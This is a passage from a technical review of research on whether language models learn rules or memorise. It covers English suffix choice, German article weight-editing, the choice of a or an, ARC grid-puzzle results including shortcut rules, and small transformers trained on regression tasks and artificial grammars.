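|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| *-ish* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 72% | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| *-ous* | 56% | 64% | 50% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counts distinct words came closest to the speakers. The researchers infer that people and language models both use analogy, but that people count a word such as *manipulativeness* only once, however often they have heard it. With 50 adjectives per ending, GPT-4's scores on the variable endings are compatible with random guessing, so they only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that newer models are even less like people. In an interview with Ravindran (2025), Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the study's authors, said that models probably need so much training data partly because they lack a human-like mental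 lexicon.

Models may take some account of the number of distinct words. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) trained GPT-2 further on a small artificial language. The model relied more on the behavior of similar contexts when a context was rare. It also did so when the group of similar contexts had many distinct members, although this effect was weaker than in the statistical model used for comparison.

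The human results also limit what the study can show about rule induction. If people choose between *-ity* and *-ness* by analogy, there may be no exact rule to find, so a model that also uses analogy has not failed to find one. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues more generally that natural languages "are not Lego sets", and that tests of language models too often assume that generalising requires algebraic rules.

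A model could therefore choose English endings by analogy and still infer a rule from data that follow one, as o1 did with the doubled fricatives. The tasks also differ, because GPT-J's preferences come from pretraining, while o1 worked from data in its prompt.

### What a change to one German article does to the others

German articles are a better place to look for a rule because the grammar determines them exactly. The word for "the" depends on the noun's gender and case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence.

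| Gender | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possessor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *der* | *den* | *dem* | *des* |
| Feminine | *die* | *die* | *der* | *der* |
| Neuter | *das* | *das* | *dem* | *des* |

"The woman" is *die Frau* as a subject, but "with the woman" is *mit der Frau*, because *mit* requires the dative. *Der* is also the article for masculine subjects, as in *der Mann*, "the man". A model that follows the grammar should treat these two uses of *der* differently.

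Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tested this in six models by changing their weights. They hid an article in a sentence and calculated the gradient for the correct article, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. They then took the difference between this gradient and the one for a wrong article. From many such differences, a small additional network learned a single change to the weights, such as one that makes the model more likely to use *der* instead of *die* with feminine subjects. They applied this change and checked its effect on every combination of gender and case.

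In five of the six models, the change made *der* more likely with feminine datives and genitives. It had apparently promoted the word *der* rather than the masculine gender. If it had made the models treat feminine nouns as masculine in every case, *mit der Frau* should have shifted towards *mit dem Frau*, making *der* less likely there. If it had affected only subjects, *mit der Frau* should have stayed the same.

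Other changes had similar side effects. One made GermanBERT, a small German model, favor *die* over *der* in feminine genitives. It raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points there, but also by 0.66 points with masculine subjects, which share neither the gender nor the case. The researchers describe a mixture, since some effects did follow the grammar and others did not.

Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each change. For changes that swapped the same two articles in different grammatical settings, the largest overlap averaged 75% to 90%, depending on the pair, compared with 39% for changes that involved different articles. They conclude that rules alone are unlikely to explain how the models choose articles, and that memorised associations play a part.

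The same result could also come from a model that works out gender and case perfectly but uses the same weights whenever it writes *der*. A change to those weights would make *der* more likely everywhere, which would look like memorisation in this test. The comparison with different articles does not rule this out, because those changes involve different words.

The researchers list several limits of the study. Their largest model, a version of LLaMA, has 3.2 billion weights, and larger models may work differently. The method finds only effects that a single direction of change can produce, so it could miss a rule that the model implements in a more scattered way. They kept the changes small to avoid damaging the models, and most probabilities moved by less than one percentage point. The program that labelled gender and case was right in 82% of the examples they checked.

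LLaMA was the only model in which *der* did not become more likely with feminine datives and genitives, which may mean that larger models memorise less. But LLaMA processes text only from left to right, and the article comes before the noun that determines it. The researchers therefore had to add a component that processes the whole sentence, which may have affected the result.

Drechsel and colleagues suggest that if models do not learn rules for such a regular system, they will not learn them for more complex ones. It seems at least as plausible that models would learn rules for more complex systems but not for this one, because the table has only 12 cells and a model saves little by replacing it with a rule. Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *MORFES*, left articles out of their test of Greek grammar for this reason. They chose mostly uncommon nouns, verbs and adjectives, whose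 forms a model is less likely to have memorised.

### One feature behind *a* and *an*

The choice between *a* and *an*, which depends only on the first sound of the next word, gave a more rule-like result. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with one to three billion weights. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and Kim and Lee looked for a direction in these numbers that separates words that follow *an* from words that follow *a*.

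They found it using words whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*, then tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. Across the three models, it classified 129 of 132 correctly, so the models had evidently not relied on the first letter.

Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial tokens, varied each one only along this direction, and had the models translate a Chinese sentence into English as "I saw a" or "I saw an" followed by the new token. The preferred article moved from *a* towards *an* as the token moved along the direction. The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, and the tokens' overall similarity to known words hardly changed. Similar experiments worked for endings in Korean and Turkish and for articles in Italian and French.

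This is good evidence that the models have a general way of choosing the article from one feature, but it is less clear what that feature represents. The researchers labelled words by the article that precedes them in Wikipedia, so the feature could simply mean "follows *an*". Setting it had little consistent effect on the models' answers when they were asked whether an artificial noun began with a vowel sound. Because the researchers set the feature themselves, the experiment also does not show how a model would assign it to a new word. Kim and Lee use "rule-like" only for the models' behaviour and do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule.

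### Made-up words in larger models

The German and English article experiments require access to a model's weights, so they can't be run on the leading commercial models. Researchers can still test those models with made-up words.

Arabic builds many words by fitting the consonants of a root into a pattern of vowels and other letters. The root *k-t-b*, associated with writing, gives *kātib*, "writer", and *maktab*, "office". *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) tested whether models could do this with real and made-up roots. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on both, even without an example in the prompt. Most other models rarely exceeded 60% and did much worse on the made-up roots, which suggests that they relied more on memorised words. However, the prompts specified the patterns, so the test did not show whether models could infer a pattern as well as apply it.

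Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that larger models could extend familiar constructions to new words, but even the largest tested did not learn from the absence of certain uses. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat". In earlier experiments, people also avoided putting made-up adjectives of the *asleep* type before a noun, but the models did not.

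Under Tenenbaum's size principle, a learner that never hears "the asleep cat" should come to favour a narrower rule that excludes the phrase. A model can generalise far beyond the words it has seen and still infer a rule that is too broad.

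## Right answers and right rules in grid and list puzzles

Language puzzles test rule induction together with vocabulary, spelling and prior knowledge of related languages. Puzzles made of coloured grids or lists of numbers avoid this. They give a few pairs of inputs and outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. A model may still have trained on the same puzzle or on many like it.

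The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. According to ARC Prize, which runs contests based on it, a puzzle typically has three example pairs and one test. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. The very small made-up puzzle below uses this format, with only two examples. A 0 is an empty cell.

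| Input 1 | Output 1 | Input 2 | Output 2 | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 7 0 | 0 7 0 | 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 0 4 |
| 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 |

The natural rule is to remove the lower object, which leaves the 4. Keeping the larger number also fits both examples, but leaves the 6. The digits are only labels for colours, so a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to think of the second rule. If the 4 and the 6 changed places, both rules would give the same answer, and a correct grid would not show which one the solver had used.

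*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored far below people on grid puzzles. But a low score does not show whether a model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested the two abilities separately, mainly with GPT-4. They used four kinds of puzzle. Each List Functions puzzle has eight example pairs of number lists, and each MiniARC puzzle has three pairs of 5-by-5 grids. MiniSCAN has 14 phrases of made-up words with their translations into colour names. ACRE asks which objects set off a machine.

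GPT-4 proposed five rules for each puzzle. A program applied them to the examples and picked the one that got the most right. If that rule still failed on some examples, GPT-4 received the failures and proposed five more, for up to three rounds. For lists and grids, GPT-4 wrote its rules in English, and a language model translated them into Python so the program could run them. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the new cases directly from the examples. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that were right and the percentage of puzzles with every answer right.

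| Puzzle | Direct, single answers | Direct, whole puzzles | Rules run by a program, single answers | Rules run by a program, whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 28.0 | 82.5 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 0 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 14.6 |

The whole-puzzle scores are more informative, because a solver with the right rule should get every new case right. On the lists, 65% of GPT-4's direct answers were correct. If each of the eight answers in a puzzle had an independent 65% chance of being correct, GPT-4 would have fully solved about 3% of the puzzles. It solved 40%, so it may have followed a rule in some of them without writing it down, although some puzzles are also easier than others. On MiniSCAN it fully solved none of the 100 puzzles, about what independent answers would give.

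GPT-4 was much worse at applying its rules than at proposing them. When it applied them itself instead of leaving this to the program, its score for whole MiniSCAN puzzles fell from more than 80% to almost zero. The gap was smaller on lists, where Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, fell from 36% to 25% of whole puzzles. MiniSCAN's rules are a small grammar that the solver has to apply repeatedly, so one mistake, which a program would not make, makes the answer wrong. Qiu and colleagues do not expect a model to match a program, but they find such a large gap puzzling because people who have worked out a rule can normally use it.

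The program also chose among the rules, so the high scores do not mean that GPT-4's first ideas were usually right. With one proposal and no revision, its rules fully solved 46% of the MiniSCAN puzzles, 42% of the list puzzles and 4% of the grids. When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to patch it instead of starting again. In one case it first proposed "remove the number 2", then changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained it and 2 otherwise. Gemini's special rule for the Komnzo root in the olympiad was a similar patch.

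Even a rule that fits the examples may not be the right one. In one list puzzle, [4, 4, 4] becomes [4, 4], [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] becomes [76, 17], and a list without repeats becomes empty. GPT-4's rule was, in essence, to remove the last occurrence of every number. One person's rule was to keep each number only if it had appeared earlier in the list. Both rules fit these examples, but for [1, 2, 2, 1], GPT-4's rule gives [1, 2] and the person's gives [2, 1].

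### Two networks that solve different puzzles

On MiniARC, GPT-4 got more single grids right by answering directly than by writing rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined this difference in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* by training a separate network for each method. Both networks started from the same Llama model with eight billion weights and trained on the same synthetic ARC puzzles. One learned to write a Python program that turns the inputs into the outputs. It wrote up to 2,048 programs for each test puzzle, and the answer could come only from those that reproduced all the examples. The other learned to predict the output grid directly, which the researchers call transduction.

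In one version of the experiment, the network that wrote programs solved 18.8% of 400 ARC puzzles and the one that predicted answers directly solved 15.3%. A combined system, which used the direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples, solved 26.5%. Each network failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. This division was much the same when the researchers retrained the networks from different random starting weights, so it was not due to chance. The program-writing network was better at counting and at combining several operations, while the direct network was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. With more training data and further techniques, the combined system reached 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%.

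About 9% of the programs that reproduced every example gave the wrong output for the test grid. So even when a puzzle is meant to have one answer, its examples can in practice fit more than one rule, though this was a fairly small problem here.

The second network trained on grids that programs had produced, and it may have learned to carry out similar operations in its weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the first network infers rules while the second interpolates. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data the two methods should in theory converge. The experiment does show that a network can answer puzzles correctly when another network trained on the same examples cannot write a working rule for them.

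### Answering from examples and stating the rule

Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, looked for the same separation within a single model. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, having each model answer directly from examples, follow a correct rule it was given, or write its own rule and then follow it.

One task used functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers from −20 to 20. Each question gave five examples. For one function, 4 became 67 and 9 became 167. The output rises by 100 when the input rises by 5, so a is 20, and b is 67 − 80 = −13. An input of 15 therefore gives 287.

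GPT-4 Turbo answered 30% of these questions correctly from the examples alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function. It could also find the function consistently when the researchers asked it for several candidates and picked the one that fitted best. It evidently did not work out the function when it answered directly, perhaps because it had no room to write out steps. For GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.0013) between stating the right function and answering correctly from examples.

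The second task was an invented language in which *lug* means "blue", *dax* means "green" and *bluf* doubles the colour before it, so *lug bluf* is "blue blue". GPT-4 Turbo stated the meaning of *lug* correctly up to 88% of the time, depending on how it chose among its guesses, but the meaning of *bluf* at most 23% of the time. Again, whether it stated a word's meaning correctly was only weakly related to whether it translated phrases with that word correctly from examples. It translated better with its own rules, some of them wrong, than with the correct ones.

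The researchers also gave the models sentence pairs in Kalamang, from which they had to infer the meanings of words and answer 18 questions about the grammar, such as whether the subject comes before the verb. The GPT models got only four or five of the 18 right, and most models got between 10% and 20% of the words right. Writing these rules down first did not usually improve the translations. Correct word meanings correlated with slightly higher chrF scores, but copying a few correct words into a bad translation would be enough to raise its score.

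Liu and colleagues conclude that models may use quite different mechanisms for similar-looking prompts. A weaker reading is also possible, because they asked for the rule and the answer in separate prompts, and a model may work out a function on one occasion and miss it on another. The lack of correlation shows that a model's stated rule was a poor guide to its direct answers, but the model may still have used a rule to produce them.

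### Right grids with unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked three reasoning models for the rule and the answer together. They used ConceptARC, a set of relatively easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids. They sorted the stated rules into those that captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, those that fitted the examples in another way, and those that did not fit. People had solved the same puzzles and written down their rules for an earlier study. The last three columns of the table cover only correct grids.

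| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The unintended rules often treated the colour codes as numbers, like the second rule in the made-up puzzle. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule sorted the least frequent colours by their numbers and returned the second, which gave the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule removed the two smallest shapes and used the colour numbers to break ties, which fitted the examples but gave a wrong grid. Other shortcuts did not use these numbers. To find the lowest shape in an overlapping stack,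 Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.

Such shortcuts are less reliable than the intended rules. The paper also classifies the rules stated with wrong grids, and combining these figures with those for right grids gives a success rate for each kind of rule. o3 got about 96% of grids right when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are almost the same.

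The comparison with people is less secure. People saw coloured squares while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The table leaves out the 19% of people's rules for correct grids that the researchers could not classify, and the researchers had no human rules for wrong grids. The models also did not always repeat a shortcut on the same grid. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases.

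With images instead of digits, however, scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 got 29% of grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, and Gemini got 6% right but stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so they could identify the rule and still draw the wrong answer.

Beger and colleagues tested how much models depend on the digits by replacing them with symbols such as ! and ? and giving the puzzles to GPT-5.2. On the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, its scores in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had adapted to the digits in training. But as with scrambled spelling, the new format may simply be harder for a model to read. Swapping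 the digits with one another, so that every 3 becomes a 7, for example, would keep the familiar format and still disrupt any rule based on their size.

### Scores in late 2026

All these results describe models that have since fallen far behind. The best program in the 2024 ARC contest solved about 54% of its private test puzzles, and a preview version of o3 then reached 88% on a similar set. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for all the leading models of November 2026, and its figures for the two later benchmarks show how quickly scores rose during that year:

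| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original but harder puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) included only test puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with small interactive games. The model has to explore each game, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach that goal. Inkling 2 Small did well on the fixed puzzles but failed almost completely at the games.

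Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with standard software, which let the model carry forward only the notes it saved. With software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, the model scored 99.9%. It could evidently infer how the games worked but lost much of what it had inferred when it had to rely on its notes.

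The leaderboard scores only answers, not rules, so it cannot show directly whether current models still take shortcuts. But GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% limits how often it could have done so. If shortcuts fail on ARC-AGI-2 as often as o3's did on ConceptARC, about 45% of the time, GPT-6.2 could have relied on them in at most 9% of the puzzles, or about 21% if it made two independent attempts at each, as the benchmark allows. The test puzzles are not public, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the answers, although ARC Prize notes that some outside parties may have seen the puzzles when models were tested through their servers.

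Smaller open models are less consistent. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of three. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of individual grids right. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%). Every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

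If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or had no idea, the 63% and the 24% would be about the same. If its ten answers to each puzzle were independent, it would fully solve only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual behavior seems to be between these two cases. Some failures may be slips, since a model that had the right rule but got one grid in ten wrong would fully solve only 35% of its puzzles. Others probably come from rules that fit the three examples but not all the tests. A benchmark with one test grid per puzzle would often miss these wrong rules.

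### Did the model use the rule it stated?

A model may use a rule that it cannot state, as people do in their native language, so a test that asks for the rule may underestimate the model. A model may also state a rule that it did not use, as the models in the olympiad could have done in their explanations.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it. For text puzzles, it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. A match is more informative when the grid is wrong, since any valid rule would match a correct grid. o3's rules failed to match its grids in only 1.9% of cases, so even if all of those grids were wrong, its rules would still match about nine in ten of its wrong grids. Half of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that also fitted the examples. The model could have written these rules afterwards to describe its mistakes, but it would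 be hard to invent a rule that fitted both the examples and a grid that had come from a vague resemblance.

Qiu and colleagues removed this doubt by having a program run the rule, and Lam did the same with written grammars. But this method does not show whether the model uses the rule when it answers alone. GPT-4 applied its own rules poorly, which suggests that it often did not.

Reasoning models give researchers more to examine because they write out their steps. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote down the correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections without being prompted. Steps written before the answer are better evidence of how a model chose its answer than a rule written afterwards,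 though the model may still leave out something that influenced its choice.

Mondorf and colleagues looked for evidence beyond what models write by comparing their internal representations of different puzzles. The representations cluster by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles have different concepts and quite different rules. The models therefore seem to represent something more general than the individual examples. But the clusters show only that the information is present in the model. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the representation of an operation and see whether the output grid changes to match, much as Kim and Lee did with the feature behind *a* and *an*.

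## Models trained from scratch on known data

Only the developers of the leading models know what training data they used, so most evidence about recall has been indirect. Researchers can get direct evidence by training a model themselves and choosing all of its data, so that they know which problems it was trained on. In simple cases, they can also calculate how a model that had only memorized those problems would answer a new one.

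### Two ideal predictors

The clearest case is a number task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example of a task has eight random inputs, x, and one output:

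y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the network has to predict each output from the examples before it. The vector w serves as the unstated rule and never appears in the prompt. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random and trained the network only on those, with new inputs and new noise every time. They then tested it on the training tasks and on new tasks drawn the same way.

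The best possible answer depends on which tasks a solver thinks it may meet. A memorising predictor considers only the training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th training task, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights pᵢ add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with an equal prior for every training task and zero prior for any other task.

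Ridge regression considers every possible list of numbers, with a prior that favours smaller ones:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X contains the inputs of one example, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without σ², this would be ordinary least squares. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to noise. If each example has a single input, the formula becomes ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

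A made-up example shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose each input is a single number and the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. The prompt has two examples, with inputs 1 and 2, and noise adds 0.4 and 0.3 to their outputs. Both predictors must give the output for an input of 3.

| Task | Outputs in the prompt | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression | Correct answer without noise |
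|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, in training | 1.4 and 2.3 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 3 |
| w = 2, new | 2.4 and 4.3 | 3.00 | 6.29 | 6 |

In the first row, the squared errors add up to 0.25 for w = 1 and 24.25 for w = −1, so the memorising predictor gives practically all the weight to w = 1, the correct value. Ridge regression estimates w as 6/5.25, or 1.14, which is slightly too high because of the noise. In the second row, neither training task fits, but w = 1 fits far better than w = −1, so the memorising predictor again gives it practically all the weight. Ridge regression estimates w as 11/5.25, or 2.10.

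More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 2, but they would not help the memorising predictor. Its estimate is an average of the training tasks, so it can only interpolate within their convex hull.

### From the first predictor to the second

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor. It did about as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor.

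Raventós and colleagues also trained the network on more examples of the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, this made its answers less like those of ridge regression, as one would expect if it were memorising the tasks better. By 32,768 tasks, the extra examples instead made its answers more like those of ridge regression, and it could solve new tasks about as well as possible. Yet training rewarded only accuracy on the training tasks, where the memorising predictor would have scored better.

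The researchers tested whether the network was still memorising, but too imprecisely to tell so many tasks apart. They replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred predictor, which interpolates in the looser sense that critics of language models have in mind. Nobody has been able to rule out interpolation so directly in a commercial model.

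Another test used new tasks halfway between two training tasks, rescaled to their average length. A network that relies on memorised training tasks should do poorly on these. With 32 training tasks, the network did as badly as the memorising predictor. With 1,024, it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

The number of tasks needed was also modest. It doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32, and reached roughly 65,000 at 32 inputs, while the number of tasks required to cover the whole space grows exponentially.

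However, the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients. The network learned one general procedure for finding these, and never had to discover that the outputs follow a linear equation. Solving a language puzzle often also requires working out what kind of rule applies. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so nobody can say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

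### Simple predictors first, accurate ones later

A network can learn ridge regression even though memorising gives a lower training error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained transformers on regression and two other problems, guessing the mix of balls in an urn and labelling items. In all three, the networks behaved mostly like a memorising predictor or a general one, depending on how many tasks they were trained on and for how long.

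The researchers treat training itself as a use of Bayes' rule, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is how much more accurate the memorising predictor is than the general one on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general predictors. The researchers estimated them by writing each predictor as a program with its data and compressing it with ordinary software. The memorising predictor must list every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The network's answer should then be a mixture of the two predictors' answers, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

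For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.02, and the complexity term is 6 (all invented values). After 10,000 steps, η is 2 − 6 = −4, and memorising has a weight of 2%. After 90,000 steps the weight is 50%, and after 250,000 it is 98%. The network generalises at first because the general predictor is simpler, and it memorises later because evidence for the more accurate predictor keeps accumulating. With a complexity term of 12, the weight would reach 50% after 360,000 steps instead of 90,000.

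Only α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The formula reproduced the regression networks' answers with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and did similarly well on the other tasks. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

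Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with very many tasks, their networks in the urn task kept drifting slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that regression networks above the threshold only moved closer to ridge regression. This difference may matter little in practice, because when the two predictors give almost the same answers, ΔL is tiny and the switch could take longer than anyone would train a network. The formula is also limited to two predictors, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to answers on the training tasks, not on new ones.

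The two methods may also help each other as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a network could solve from its weights or from the prompt. The network eventually settled on a combination of the two. Learning from the prompt appeared earlier and then faded, and the paper argues that it may have emerged only because the two strategies helped each other develop.

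### Generalising and memorising in artificial grammars

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) looks for the same sequence in language. The researchers invented a language with 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence has a word from each of the classes A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a word from class U at the beginning or the end. Words from classes A to E can be combined in 100,000 ways. The researchers trained small transformers on half of these combinations and kept 5,000 others for testing.

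Because the language is so simple, they could calculate how well a model should predict a sentence if it had learned only the grammar. They measured this in bits, with a sentence of probability one in 2ⁿ counting as n bits. A model that has learned nothing assigns equal probability to each of the 60 words at each of the six positions, which gives 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar spreads its probability evenly over two positions for U and ten words for each class, which gives log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits. Learning the grammar therefore reduces the total by 14.51 bits. If a model achieves a larger reduction on the training sentences, it must have memorised something specific to those sentences.

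Early in training, the loss on training sentences and the loss on unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three sizes of model, so the models were evidently learning the word classes and not just individual sentences. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the larger two, the loss on training sentences later fell below it, while the loss on unseen sentences rose again, especially in the largest model. By the end, the largest model assigned almost every training sentence a higher probability than almost every unseen one.

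Even a model that had memorised the training set perfectly would average only one bit below 20.93 on those sentences, because the set contains half of all grammatical sentences. The rise in bits for unseen sentences has no such limit, so it is the clearer sign of memorising.

Wang and colleagues also studied models trained on another small language, in which words of class M always precede words of class N. They gave the models artificial words, taken from the empty regions between real words in the space where the model represents them. Early in training, the models predicted a word from class N after an artificial word at the centre of class M, as they would after a real one. The largest model later stopped doing this but still usually predicted the right class after real M words, so it had changed from representing the class as a region to representing it as a set of separate points.

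The researchers offer these results as evidence against Morris and colleagues (2026), who propose that models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. Houghton and Kapatsinski warn that learners which only memorise can seem to learn classes first, but this does not apply here because the test sentences were new combinations. However, to handle the new sentences, a model only had to swap words within a class, which is about the simplest generalisation a grammar allows. The late memorising phase also depends on repetition. By the end, the models had seen the training sentences about 128 times, while large language models see most of their text far fewer times.

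Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, separate the two processes one string at a time. They compare an English speaker and a German speaker who have both learned a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it anyway, so less of the performance depends on memory. They apply the same idea to models:

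memorisation = (best loss without the string − loss with it) / best loss without the string

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the string. If the lowest loss a model reaches without ever training on a string is 0.5, and training on the string brings it down to 0.3, a 40% drop, the score is 0.4. In experiments with 18 open models and ten artificial languages, models had memorised some strings before they reached their best performance on the language as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot feasibly learn a language well without memorising some of it.

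This does not contradict the grammar study, whose averages could hide early memorisation of a few sentences. In Ghosh and colleagues' languages, some strings are much more common than others, and the rare ones crossed the memorisation threshold first because the model could learn less about them from other strings. A model can therefore have both a general rule and memorised exceptions, as GPT-J may have for English endings.

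### A model with an elementary-school education

Artificial languages are far simpler than real text. In *LittleLearner* (August 2026), Li, Zeller and colleagues tried to keep the same control with ordinary English. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11. They trained LittleLearner, a model with five billion weights, on the remaining 88 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained an identical model on unfiltered pages from the same collection.

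The filter first discarded pages with too many words that people learn late, then used classifiers trained on the school curriculum, and finally removed pages with advanced formulas or terms. In one set of texts labelled by grade, it let through none of the advanced passages and only 35% of the elementary ones. In a second set, it let through about 2.5% of the advanced passages, but only three of those contained advanced ideas. A search of the finished collection for 126 advanced phrases found them in 0.09% of passages.

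The model trained on filtered data correctly explained gravity as a force that pulls things down, but described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". It scored about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data on elementary mathematics and much worse on problems from later grades.

Li and colleagues then tried three ways of extending the model's abilities, starting with making it larger. As they increased it from 0.6 billion to 5 billion weights, its scores rose clearly on elementary problems and somewhat in Grades 6 and 7, but hardly at all in Grade 8.

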